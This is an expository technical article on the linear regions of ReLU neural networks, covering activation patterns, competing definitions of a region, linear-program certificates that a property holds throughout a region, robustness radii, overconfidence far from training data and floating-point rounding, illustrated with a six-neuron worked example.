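# Linear regions of ReLU networks as an exact test of whether two inputs receive the same computation

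## ReLU networks, activation patterns and linear regions

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network whose hidden units all apply $\max(0, x)$, which keeps positive values and sets all others to zero. Such a network divides its input space into regions and computes a single affine map $W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$ on each, multiplying the input by a matrix and adding a constant vector. Researchers have counted these regions since about 2014, mostly to measure how complicated a function a network can represent. The regions also matter for predicting what a network will do, because two inputs in the same region go through exactly the same arithmetic. A proof about that arithmetic therefore covers both inputs, even if the network has only been run on one of them.

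An evaluator can test only finitely many inputs and must infer how the model behaves on the rest. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that generalizing from tested to untested conditions requires enough trials to tell signal from noise, test inputs that resemble the ones met in use, and robustness that extends beyond the particular prompts in the test. Running enough trials is already hard when failures are rare. Suppose an evaluator wants to tell a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts from one that does so once in 2,000. By Kaur's calculation, seeing no harmful output in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of facing the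 worse model by 0.77, which is very little evidence.

Calculations like this treat prompts as independent draws from a pool, so they give no reason to expect a particular untested input to behave like a particular tested one. Sharing a linear region does give such a reason. It is exact and requires no sampling or assumptions about where inputs come from. How often inputs of practical interest share a region is a separate question.

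### Neurons and layers

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies ReLU to the pre-activation to produce its output. A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same inputs, and in a feedforward network the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer usually has no ReLU.

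Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that a stack of layers with no nonlinearity collapses into one affine map, however many layers it has. ReLU multiplies a neuron's pre-activation by 1 if it is positive (the neuron is on) and by 0 if it is zero or negative (the neuron is off). Both operations are linear, so the network is nonlinear only because its neurons switch between on and off as the input changes.

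A small network makes all of this checkable by hand. It comes from Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. It has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, two hidden layers of three neurons each, one output, and no biases. Writing $h_1$ to $h_6$ for the outputs of the six neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \quad h_2 = \max(0, y), \quad h_3 = \max(0, -y)$$

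$$h_4 = \max(0, -h_1 + h_2 - h_3), \quad h_5 = \max(0, h_2), \quad h_6 = \max(0, h_3)$$

$$f(x, y) = h_4 - h_5 + h_6$$

Since $h_2 - h_3$ equals $y$ whatever the sign of $y$, neuron 4 outputs $\max(0, y - \max(0, x))$, and neurons 5 and 6 together contribute $-y$. The sum simplifies to $f(x, y) = \max(-y, \min(0, -x))$.

### From an activation pattern to an affine map

The activation pattern of an input is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. Fix one pattern. For each hidden layer, write down a diagonal matrix $D$ with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. For inputs with this pattern, applying ReLU to a layer's pre-activations is the same as multiplying them by $D$. A network with two hidden layers then computes

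$$f(\mathbf{x}) = W_3 D_2 \big( W_2 D_1 ( W_1 \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1 ) + \mathbf{b}_2 \big) + \mathbf{b}_3,$$

and multiplying out the brackets gives

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \underbrace{W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1}_{W}\, \mathbf{x} + \underbrace{W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 \mathbf{b}_1 + W_3 D_2 \mathbf{b}_2 + \mathbf{b}_3}_{\mathbf{b}}.$$

Adding layers only adds factors to the matrix products. $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ depend on the weights, the biases and the activation pattern, so the input affects them only through the pattern. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, write out the general formula and note that one forward pass on an input is enough to evaluate it, since the pass shows which neurons are on. The construction is still in use. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, insert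 the same 0/1 masks into the product of weight matrices to study the algebraic relations among a network's maps.

To find which inputs have the chosen pattern, we work through the network layer by layer. Each first-layer pre-activation is an affine function of the input, so the condition that a neuron is on, or off, is one linear inequality. The inputs that satisfy it form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Second-layer pre-activations are not affine over the whole input space, but they are affine over the inputs that satisfy the first-layer inequalities, because those inequalities fix which first-layer neurons are on. The coefficients come from multiplying out the layers as before, and the second-layer on/off conditions are again linear inequalities. Repeating this for every layer gives one half-space per hidden neuron. The intersection of these half-spaces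 is the activation region, which contains exactly the inputs with the chosen pattern.

In the six-neuron network, the pattern 110110 means that neurons 1, 2, 4 and 5 are on and neurons 3 and 6 are off. The first-layer conditions are $x > 0$, $y > 0$ and $-y \le 0$. The first layer then outputs $(x, y, 0)$, so the second-layer pre-activations are $y - x$, $y$ and $0$, and the pattern also requires $y - x > 0$, $y > 0$ and $0 \le 0$. These six conditions reduce to $x > 0$ and $y > x$, which define the wedge between the vertical axis and the diagonal. The network's output there is $(y - x) - y + 0 = -x$.

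An intersection of half-spaces is convex, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that activation regions are convex by the same layer-by-layer induction, and shows that this holds for any piecewise linear activation function, not only ReLU. Convexity makes it possible to certify that a whole segment has one pattern by checking only its endpoints. The inputs $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 10)$ both have the pattern 110110, so every input on the segment between them has it too, and the output along that segment falls steadily from $-1$ to $-3$.

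Most strings of zeros and ones belong to no input at all. Six neurons allow 64 strings, but neurons 2 and 3 can never both be on, since $y$ cannot be positive and negative at once, and other strings fail for similar reasons. Only seven patterns occur:

| Pattern | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 010110 | $x \le 0$, $y > 0$ | $0$ |
| 000000 | $x \le 0$, $y = 0$ | $0$ |
| 001001 | $x \le 0$, $y < 0$ | $-y$ |
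| 101001 | $x > 0$, $y < 0$ | $-y$ |
| 100000 | $x > 0$, $y = 0$ | $0$ |
| 110010 | $x > 0$, $0 < y \le x$ | $-y$ |
| 110110 | $x > 0$, $y > x$ | $-x$ |

### Why later boundaries bend

Each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a hyperplane (a straight line in two dimensions). Boundaries from later layers have corners. In the example, neuron 4 has pre-activation zero where $y = \max(0, x)$. Left of the vertical axis, neuron 1 is off and contributes nothing, so neuron 4's boundary is the horizontal line $y = 0$. Right of the axis, neuron 1 is on and contributes $-x$, so the boundary is the diagonal $y = x$. The corner is at the origin, where neuron 4's boundary meets neuron 1's.

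In general, a later neuron's pre-activation stays the same affine function only while all the neurons before it keep their states. Where its boundary crosses an earlier neuron's boundary, one of its inputs switches between an affine function and zero, so the boundary's slope changes. The two pieces of the boundary still meet, because the network's function is continuous. In a blog post with drawings of a small network's regions, the trading firm Jane Street points out that a later boundary can also stop. For example, if every first-layer neuron is off in some area and a second-layer neuron has bias $-1$, that second-layer neuron cannot switch on there.

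Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, illustrate a network with three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The first-layer neurons' boundaries are three straight lines that cut the plane into seven regions. The second-layer neuron's boundary is a closed loop that passes through six of these regions, with one straight segment in each. It splits each of the six in two, making thirteen regions in total. Such a boundary is usually called a "bent hyperplane", though Gaines and Bi warn that, unlike a real hyperplane, it can cross itself or consist of separate parts.

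Linear regions are convex even though neurons' boundaries can bend. A boundary bends only where it meets another neuron's boundary, and that other boundary cuts the area at the bend, so no region has a corner pointing into it. For example, the area below neuron 4's bent line has an inward corner at the origin, but neuron 1's boundary passes through that corner and divides the area there.

### Six definitions of a region

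So far "region" has meant the set of inputs with one activation pattern, but Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of the term across 22 papers, no two of them equivalent.

| Name | What counts as one region | Count in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with one activation pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | An activation region of full dimension | 5 |
| Convex region | One cell of a subdivision into polyhedra, with one affine map per cell and as few cells as possible | 4 |
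| Open connected region | A largest open, connected set on which the function is affine | 3 |
| Closed connected region | A largest closed, connected set of full dimension on which the function is affine | 3 |
| Affine region | A largest set of full dimension on which the function is affine, connected or not | 3 |

No count in the table is larger than the one above it. Stargalla and colleagues state this ordering for every ReLU network and give examples in which each inequality is strict.

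The step from seven to five drops the patterns 000000 and 100000, whose regions are the two halves of the horizontal axis and have no area. How a paper treats pre-activations of exactly zero can affect much more than these thin regions. Hanin and Rolnick define activation regions by strict inequalities, so an input with any pre-activation at exactly zero belongs to no region. With randomly drawn weights and biases, this excludes only the boundaries. In the six-neuron network it excludes every input, because neuron 5 has pre-activation exactly zero wherever $y \le 0$, and neuron 6 wherever $y \ge 0$. Stargalla and colleagues count zero as off, which gives every input a pattern.

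The remaining counts depend only on the function. It has three linear maps on areas of full dimension, $0$, $-x$ and $-y$. The area where the output is $-y$ consists of the lower half-plane and the wedge under the diagonal, and it isn't convex. The points $(-2, -0.5)$ and $(2, 1.5)$ both lie in it, but at their midpoint, $(0, 0.5)$, the output is $0$ and not $-0.5$. Covering this area takes two convex cells, which makes four convex regions in total. A cut straight down from the origin gives two such cells, but so does a slightly tilted one, so the function doesn't determine which convex region an input belongs to.

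Open and closed connected regions sound interchangeable, and in the example their counts agree. Zanotti (2025), in *Bounds on the Number of Pieces in Continuous Piecewise Affine Functions*, gives a function where they differ:

$$\min\big(y,\ \max(-1, -x),\ \max(3 - 2x, -x)\big)$$

This function equals $-x$ on two areas of the plane that do not touch, one with $x$ below 1 and one with $x$ above 3. It equals $y$ on an area between them, but $y$ and $-x$ are equal along the segment from $(1, -1)$ to $(3, -3)$. A closed region can include this segment, which joins the two areas into one and gives four regions. The count is five if regions must be open, because the segment has no width and so cannot be part of an open region where the function equals $-x$.

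These counts can differ by more than one. In a companion paper, *Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in $\mathbb{R}^2$* (2025), Zanotti draws a function with seven affine maps that needs eight connected pieces, or ten if the pieces must be convex, and notes that adding shifted copies of it makes the differences arbitrarily large. Some published work has gotten these distinctions wrong. Stargalla and colleagues report, for example, that an algorithm meant to find closed connected regions merges activation regions in a way that cannot produce them in general, though with a small change it counts open connected regions correctly.

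Of the six definitions, the activation region and the open connected region matter most for asking whether two inputs receive the same computation. Hanin and Rolnick use "linear region" to mean an open connected region, and they complain that the literature often conflates it with an activation region.

### The same neurons or the same function

Activation regions depend on how a network is wired, whereas linear regions depend only on the function it computes. Replacing the network with a differently wired one that computes the same function can therefore change which inputs turn on the same neurons, but not which inputs have the same affine function applied to them. For example, adding a seventh neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero would split some activation regions in two and leave every linear region unchanged.

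Within one network, the same pattern implies the same affine function, because the pattern and the weights determine $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$. But different patterns can also give the same affine function. In the six-neuron network, neurons 1, 2 and 5 are on at $(2, 1)$, and neurons 3 and 6 are on at $(-1, -1)$. The two inputs have no active neuron in common, yet both lie in the linear region where the output is $-y$. At $(2, 1)$ the value passes through neurons 2 and 5 and the output layer negates it, while at $(-1, -1)$ the first layer negates the value and it passes through neurons 3 and 6.

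Which notion to use depends on the question. Someone who cares only about outputs can treat $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ as the same case, but someone who reads the network's internal activations, say to monitor it, cannot. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, used activation regions to explain input-output behavior. Their method, OpenBox, explains a classification by the coefficients of the affine map that applies to the input. All inputs with the same activation pattern share a map, so they receive identical explanations. Their classifiers end in a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, which isn't piecewise linear. This doesn't affect the result, because every input in the region goes through the same affine map and then the same softmax.

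The example is contrived, since patterns 001001 and 101001 compute the same map only because the weight from neuron 1 to neuron 6 is exactly zero. If that weight were 0.01, the output in the lower right quadrant would be $-y + 0.01x$, while the output in the lower left would still be $-y$. Coincidences like this need exact equalities among weights. Hanin and Rolnick prove that for all weight settings outside a set of measure zero, two different patterns give different gradients, provided each pattern has at least one neuron on in every layer. If a whole layer is off, the later layers receive only zeros and the output is constant whatever the earlier neurons do. Many activation regions can therefore merge into one linear region, even with generic weights.

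In an ordinary trained network, then, probably few pairs of inputs have exactly the same map but different activation patterns. Networks with many weights deliberately set to zero, as after pruning, may be an exception, because their weights can fall in the measure-zero set that the argument excludes.

A pattern also determines the map only while the weights stay fixed. Finkel and colleagues note that two networks can realise the same set of patterns and compute different functions. For example, doubling the output weights of the six-neuron network doubles every output but leaves all seven patterns on the same inputs. Finkel and colleagues also prove that, for networks without biases, at almost every weight setting a small enough change to the weights leaves the set of full-dimensional patterns unchanged. The maps for those patterns can still change, so an evaluator has to recompute $W$ and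 $\mathbf{b}$ after any further training, even for an input whose pattern hasn't changed.

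## Proving a property for every input in one region

Running a network once on an input $\mathbf{x}$ is enough to find the inequalities that define the input's region and the affine map $W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$ that the network computes there. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, point out that $W$ is the network's Jacobian at $\mathbf{x}$, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input coordinate. This gives a shortcut to the map, because standard machine learning software computes $W$ automatically, and subtracting $W\mathbf{x}$ from the output at $\mathbf{x}$ leaves $\mathbf{b}$.

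For a large class of output properties, an evaluator can solve a linear program to determine exactly whether a property holds for every input in the region, including untested ones. This is the best argument for treating a single region as the unit of generalization.

### The linear program

A linear program finds the largest value of a linear function over all points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Write the region's inequalities as $A\mathbf{z} \le \mathbf{d}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is any input and each hidden neuron supplies one row. Write the property as $\mathbf{c}^\top f(\mathbf{z}) \le \tau$, where $\mathbf{c}$ assigns a weight to each output and $\tau$ is a threshold. On the region, $f(\mathbf{z}) = W\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$, so the program is

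$$\max_{\mathbf{z}}\ \mathbf{c}^\top (W\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A\mathbf{z} \le \mathbf{d}.$$

If the maximum is at most $\tau$, the evaluator has proved that the property holds on the whole region. If the maximum is larger, or if the value can grow without limit, some input breaks the property. The solver can produce such an input, and the evaluator can confirm the failure by running the network on it.

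A neuron is on only if its pre-activation is strictly above zero, but linear programs can't include strict inequalities. Allowing zero adds only points on the region's boundary, and the bound stays the same because the network's function is continuous.

Classification fits this form because class $k$ beats class $s$ wherever the score of $k$ minus the score of $s$ is positive, and this difference is affine on the region. With $K$ classes, $K - 1$ linear programs therefore show whether the predicted class ever changes there. Adding a softmax makes no difference, because it preserves the order of the scores. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) uses this to explain why a learned control policy chose one action and not another. The method adds to the region's inequalities the conditions under which the other action would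 score highest, then uses a linear program to determine whether any input satisfies them all. If none does, the policy cannot choose the other action anywhere in the region. The method also uses linear programs to remove redundant inequalities, which shortens the explanation. The paper gives algorithms but no experiments.

Proving "A and B" takes one linear program for each part. "A or B" fails only where both parts fail, so a single program can search for an input where both do. The weights in $\mathbf{c}$ can also apply to hidden neurons, whose values are affine on the region too, so the method covers a monitor that computes a weighted sum of internal activations. Limits on the input, such as requiring every pixel value in an image to lie between 0 and 1, add rows to the program's constraints.

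Proving a property within one region takes little computation compared with verifying a whole network. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, whereas exact verification of a ReLU network is NP-complete, as Singla and Feizi (2019) note in their survey of earlier methods in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*. Verifying the whole network is hard because a verifier may have to consider many combinations of on/off ReLU states, while a single region has only one.

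An engineer can also choose a property first and train the network to have a region where it holds. The training method *mPOLICE* (2025) starts with several convex sets of inputs, each with an affine constraint on the output. It adjusts the weights and biases so that each set has its own activation pattern. The network is then exactly affine on each set, so the constraint can hold throughout the set. The trained network takes no longer to run.

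### The same function but not the same behavior

In the six-neuron network, the region with pattern 110110 consists of the inputs with $x > 0$ and $y > x$, and the output there is $-x$. To check that the output is at most 0 throughout the region, a linear program maximizes $-x$ subject to $-x \le 0$ and $x - y \le 0$. The maximum is 0, so the property holds for every input in the region, including $(0.5, 2)$ and $(1000, 5000)$.

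The network passes a test of the property "output above $-1$" at $(0.5, 2)$, where the output is $-0.5$, but fails at $(3, 4)$, where the output is $-3$. Both inputs lie in the region, and the network applies the same affine map to both. The linear program detects the failure because $x$ can grow without bound inside the region, so the output $-x$ has no lower limit.

The network applies the same function to every input in a region, but showing that a property holds at one input doesn't show that it holds at the others. If $(0.5, 2)$ passes a test and $(3, 4)$ has the same pattern, $(3, 4)$ could still fail unless the property has been checked on the whole region.

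When the check fails, the inputs in the region that satisfy the linear property still form a smaller convex set, here the strip with $0 < x < 1$ and $y > x$. Croce and colleagues divide each region of a classifier this way, with one piece for each predicted class. All the pieces of a region share one affine map, but the network predicts a different class on each.

Inputs with different correct labels can share a region in trained networks too. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) trained classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with an extra training term that enlarges the regions. In the network with the largest regions, some visually similar digits, such as 1s and 7s, ended up in the same region. The network can still classify both correctly, because a single affine map can give different outputs for a 1 and a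 7. But the fact that two images share a region isn't enough to infer the correct label of one from the label of the other.

### The largest ball around an input

An evaluator normally has to compute a new input's activation pattern to tell whether the input lies in a certified region. This requires running the network, which also produces the output, so the certificate seems to save no work for an input the evaluator already has.

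I think this objection is correct, but certificates are mostly useful for inputs that nobody has collected, such as all the readings a noisy sensor might produce around a true value. Here the evaluator needs to know that a whole set lies inside the region, and the simplest such set is a ball around a tested input.

Inside the region, the pre-activation $z_j$ of neuron $j$ is an affine function of the input. A step $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ changes it by $\nabla z_j \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}$, which is at most the length of the gradient times the length of the step. The neuron cannot switch until this change reaches $|z_j(\mathbf{x})|$, so its boundary is $|z_j(\mathbf{x})| / \|\nabla z_j(\mathbf{x})\|_2$ away. The nearest boundary sets the radius:

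$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \min_j \frac{|z_j(\mathbf{x})|}{\|\nabla z_j(\mathbf{x})\|_2}.$$

Lee and colleagues prove that this is the radius of the largest Euclidean ball around $\mathbf{x}$ that fits inside its region. Croce and colleagues derive a version for other measures of distance. For example, if noise can shift every coordinate by up to a fixed amount, the ball becomes a cube and the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

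The table shows this calculation for two inputs in the example. Neuron 6 receives zero throughout the region, so it has no boundary there and is not included in the minimum.

| Neuron | Pre-activation in the region | Length of gradient | Distance from $(0.5, 2)$ | Distance from $(3, 4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x$ | $1$ | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | $y$ | $1$ | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | $-y$ | $1$ | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | $y - x$ | $\sqrt{2}$ | 1.06 | 0.71 |
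| 5 | $y$ | $1$ | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | $0$ | $0$ | – | – |

The largest ball that stays inside the region has radius 0.5 when centered at $(0.5, 2)$ and about 0.71 when centered at $(3, 4)$. The two inputs are 3.2 apart, so neither ball contains the other input, even though both inputs are in the region. The nearest boundary limits a ball's radius, so the ball can be tiny even when the region extends far in other directions, whereas the linear program covers the whole region.

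Computing the radius requires the gradient of every hidden neuron. Lee and colleagues avoid running backpropagation once per neuron. They freeze each neuron in its current on or off state, which makes the network affine, then feed it the zero vector and one unit vector for each input coordinate. Subtracting the zero vector's pre-activations from a unit vector's gives every neuron's derivative along that coordinate. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this takes 785 inputs, which can run in parallel. For color images with about 270,000 input values, Lee and colleagues found the exact calculation too demanding without a cluster of GPUs and estimated the stability of gradients by sampling instead.

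The radii they measured are small. For an ordinary four-layer network on MNIST, the median radius over test images was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in the usual 256 levels, changing one pixel by one level moves the image a distance of about 0.004. A ball of the median radius around a test image would then contain no other image that a standard file could store.

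A similar formula gives the distance to a change of class. For each other class, it divides the gap between the predicted class's score and that class's score by the length of the gap's gradient. The smallest result is the distance at which the region's affine map would predict a different class. If it is no larger than $r(\mathbf{x})$, it is the exact distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. Otherwise the predicted class might change just outside the region, and the formula guarantees only that the distance is at least $r(\mathbf{x})$. In the example, the nearest input to $(0.5, 2)$ that breaks "output above $-1$" is $(1, 2)$. Its distance of 0.5 is exact because it equals the radius.

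Singla and Feizi use the smaller of the two distances as their certificate and report that computing it takes about a tenth as long as earlier methods. Croce and colleagues found their guarantees slightly weaker than those of competing methods. But when they trained networks to keep boundaries away from the data, they could compute the exact distance for up to 99% of test points, depending on the dataset.

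### Reading the map directly

The affine map can also explain a prediction, as in OpenBox. *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) introduces a related method, Re3 (ReLU Region Reasoning), which also uses $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$. Multiplying an input feature by its coefficient in $W$ gives its contribution to a class score. Changing a feature and applying the same map gives the new score exactly, as long as the changed input stays in the region. In the six-neuron example, raising $x$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the output by 0.3, and raising $y$ does not change it. Re3 also uses softmax derivatives to estimate contributions to the softmax probability. These estimates describe the effect of very small changes, because softmax is nonlinear.

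Barua and colleagues tested Re3 on small networks with one hidden layer of 8 neurons, two of 8 and 4, or three of 16, 8 and 4. They used five tabular datasets with 4 to 57 features, covering iris flowers, wheat seeds, phone motion sensors, a diabetes survey and spam email, as well as MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. In some of the image experiments, convolutional layers first reduced each image to 128 features and Re3 analyzed only the later layers, so its maps and regions are exact for those features but not for the pixels.

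LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, estimate the importance of features by sampling, so their results can change from run to run. Over 50 runs with different random seeds, the average rank correlation between two runs' feature orderings ranged across datasets from 0.09 to 0.73 for LIME and from 0.51 to 0.94 for SHAP. Re3 gave the same ordering every time, as any method without randomness would, but its coefficients are also the ones the network applies.

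One iris result again shows that function and behavior can differ. In the network with three hidden layers, one region held five test flowers, three from one species and two from another, and the network applied the same map to all five.

Re3's estimate of how far an input can move before leaving its region can be too large when the network has several hidden layers. Barua and colleagues divide each pre-activation by the length of the neuron's own incoming weight vector. In the first layer, that vector is the gradient with respect to the input, so the result agrees with the ball formula. In later layers, the result is a distance in the space of the previous layer's outputs, which can be much larger than the distance in input space. If all the first-layer weights in the six-neuron network were ten times larger, neuron 4's boundary would still be 0.71 from $(3, 4)$, but dividing by its own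 weights would give 5.8. With neuron 6 left out as before, the smallest result over the other neurons would be 3, more than four times the true radius. Re3's "safe ranges" for such networks are therefore not certificates in input space.

### Regions that extend far from the data

Some regions are unbounded, and the network applies the same affine map to every input in such a region, however far out it lies. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this makes ReLU classifiers extremely confident about inputs far from any they were trained on.

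The proof multiplies an input $\mathbf{x}$ by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it along a ray. Each region is convex, so the ray cannot return to a region it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. There, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha\, \mathbf{v}_k \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_k$, where $\mathbf{v}_k$ is that class's row of the region's matrix and $a_k$ is a constant. As $\alpha$ grows, the score of the class with the largest $\mathbf{v}_k \cdot \mathbf{x}$ exceeds the others by a growing margin, and its softmax probability approaches 1. The theorem requires that no region's matrix has two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network. It then holds for almost every $\mathbf{x}$, except where two classes tie for the largest value.

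The six-neuron network becomes a two-class classifier if we fix the first class's score at 0 and use the network's output as the second's. At $(0.5, 2)$ the scores are 0 and $-0.5$, so the first class has a probability of 62%. At $(5, 20)$, ten times farther out, its probability is 99.3%, and at $(10, 40)$ it is 99.995%. A linear program would correctly certify that the first class wins throughout the region. But if all the training data lay near the origin, we would have no reason based on that data to think the first class is the right answer at $(10, 40)$.

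Hein and colleagues also tested the effect on trained image classifiers by scaling up random noise images until the network assigned 99.9% confidence to some class. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and between 8 and 28 for networks trained on three sets of color images. Adjusting the softmax's temperature, a common way to correct overconfidence, cannot remove the problem because the gap between the scores still grows without limit as the input is scaled up.

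Real inputs have limits, such as the maximum value of a pixel, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. An evaluator can add those limits to the linear program and certify only the part of the region inside them. But the limits alone don't make the network's answers correct. When Hein and colleagues moved the scaled noise images back into the valid pixel range, the ordinary networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of them. Training the networks to be unsure about noise reduced this share to between 0% and 3.4% on three of the four datasets, but it was still about 50% on the fourth.

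A certificate can prove a formal property for inputs that the network gets wrong. "The prediction is class 1" may hold across an entire region, but whether class 1 is correct depends on facts about the world that the weights don't contain. If the requirement can be written as a linear inequality, such as a maximum steering angle for a vehicle, then proving that inequality for the region proves that the network meets the requirement there.

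### Rounding errors

The proofs so far treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Rounding can undermine a proof both in the software that produces it and in the network it describes.

Linear programming solvers usually work in floating point and tolerate small violations of the inequalities, commonly around one part in a million. If the true maximum is slightly above the threshold, a solver may report a value slightly below it, and the evaluator would then accept a false certificate. Multiplying out the weight matrices to get $W$ and $A$ introduces further errors before the solver starts.

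Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes that the solver should also output evidence that a separate program can check with exact fractions. The evidence is a list $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ of nonnegative multipliers, one for each inequality. For the linear program above, the checker confirms that

$$\boldsymbol{\lambda} \ge 0, \qquad \boldsymbol{\lambda}^\top A = \mathbf{c}^\top W, \qquad \boldsymbol{\lambda}^\top \mathbf{d} + \mathbf{c}^\top \mathbf{b} \le \tau.$$

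If all three conditions hold, then for every input in the region,

$$\mathbf{c}^\top (W\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}) = \boldsymbol{\lambda}^\top A\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{c}^\top \mathbf{b} \le \boldsymbol{\lambda}^\top \mathbf{d} + \mathbf{c}^\top \mathbf{b} \le \tau.$$

For example, suppose inputs to the six-neuron network never have $y$ above 5, and we want to prove that the output $-x$ never falls below $-5$ in the region. Every input in the region satisfies $x - y \le 0$, and the input limit is $y \le 5$. Multiplying each inequality by 1 and adding them gives $x \le 5$, so $-x \ge -5$. Anyone can check this proof without knowing how the solver found the multipliers or whether it rounded during the calculation.

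Such multipliers exist whenever the bound is true, by the standard result of linear programming duality. If the weights are rational, the multipliers can be rational too. This covers real networks, because every finite floating-point weight is exactly a fraction. Gokavarapu also avoids multiplying out the layers by keeping each neuron's pre-activation and output as separate variables, so the inequalities contain the original weights. The paper's worked examples show that the checking works, but they use only one or two ReLU neurons and don't show how it performs on a large network.

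Exact certificates remove the need to trust the solver, but the network still rounds its sums when it runs. Suppose a neuron adds 16,777,216, then 1, then $-16{,}777{,}216$. The exact sum is 1, so the neuron is on. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 16,777,216 rounds back to 16,777,216, so the final sum is 0 and the neuron is off. A proof about the exact network would therefore use a different activation pattern for this input from the one the computer produces.

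The effect is usually small, because a neuron that rounding switches on or off has a pre-activation close to zero relative to the numbers being added, and its output changes by no more than the rounding error. Later layers can magnify that change, so an evaluator can bound the total rounding error in the output and require the certified maximum to be below $\tau$ by at least that amount. A property that holds with no margin, like "output at most 0" near $x = 0$ in the example, may be true of the exact network but fail when a computer runs it.

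## Proving a property across many regions at once

A certificate for a single region fixes the state of every hidden neuron, including those that don't affect the property. In the six-neuron network, the proof of "output at most 0" for pattern 110110 assumed six on/off states, but it needed only that neuron 3 is off, which is true exactly where $y \ge 0$. The output there is the larger of $-y$ and $\min(0, -x)$, and neither can be above 0. Neuron 3 is off in five of the network's seven regions, so this argument proves the property for all five.

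A condition like "neuron 3 off" is a partial pattern, which fixes the states of some neurons and leaves the others free. Inputs that satisfy it can go through different affine maps, and the five regions here use three, $0$, $-x$ and $-y$. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the output can exceed 0 doesn't need the maps to be the same.

### Convex at the layer but not in input space

If a partial pattern includes every earlier neuron that feeds into the ones it fixes, each condition is still a linear inequality on the input, so the inputs that satisfy the pattern form a convex set. However, *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) points out that such patterns often cover very few inputs, so it also studies patterns that fix neurons only at one later layer.

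A pattern at one layer puts bounds on some of that layer's pre-activations. In a space with one coordinate for each pre-activation, every bound gives a half-space, so the set is convex. Describing the same set in input space is harder, because the pre-activations depend on which earlier neurons are on. Each combination of earlier states gives its own list of linear inequalities and therefore its own convex piece. If $\sigma$ is the layer's pattern and $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_p$ are all the possible patterns of the earlier neurons, then

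$$\sigma(\mathbf{x}) \iff \big(\sigma(\mathbf{x}) \wedge \sigma_1(\mathbf{x})\big) \vee \dots \vee \big(\sigma(\mathbf{x}) \wedge \sigma_p(\mathbf{x})\big).$$

In the six-neuron network, neuron 4 is off exactly where the output is $-y$, and that area isn't convex. It contains $(-2, -0.5)$ and $(2, 1.5)$ but not their midpoint, even though neuron 4 has the same pre-activation, $-0.5$, at both points. Checking that a neuron is off at both ends of a segment therefore doesn't prove that it is off in between, although it would if the segment lay in the layer's own space.

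Gopinath and colleagues measured how many inputs a layer pattern can cover on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system has 45 small networks, each with five inputs, 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and five possible turning advisories. In one of these networks, a pattern at layer 5 for the advisory "clear of conflict" covered 109,417 of 384,221 recorded inputs. They also extracted convex input-space pieces that covered 5,532 of those inputs. They proved 3,600 such properties in about 60 hours of solver time, an average of one minute each. The proof at layer 5 took five minutes.

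The layer-5 proof succeeded only after the pattern was strengthened to fix 48 of that layer's 50 neurons, but the pattern still left all 200 neurons in the first four layers free.

### Relaxing a full pattern

One way to find a partial pattern is to start with the full pattern of a single input and drop conditions as long as a solver can still prove the property. Gopinath and colleagues drop the conditions a whole layer at a time, beginning with the last layer. When the proof fails without a layer's conditions, they try dropping that layer's conditions one neuron at a time.

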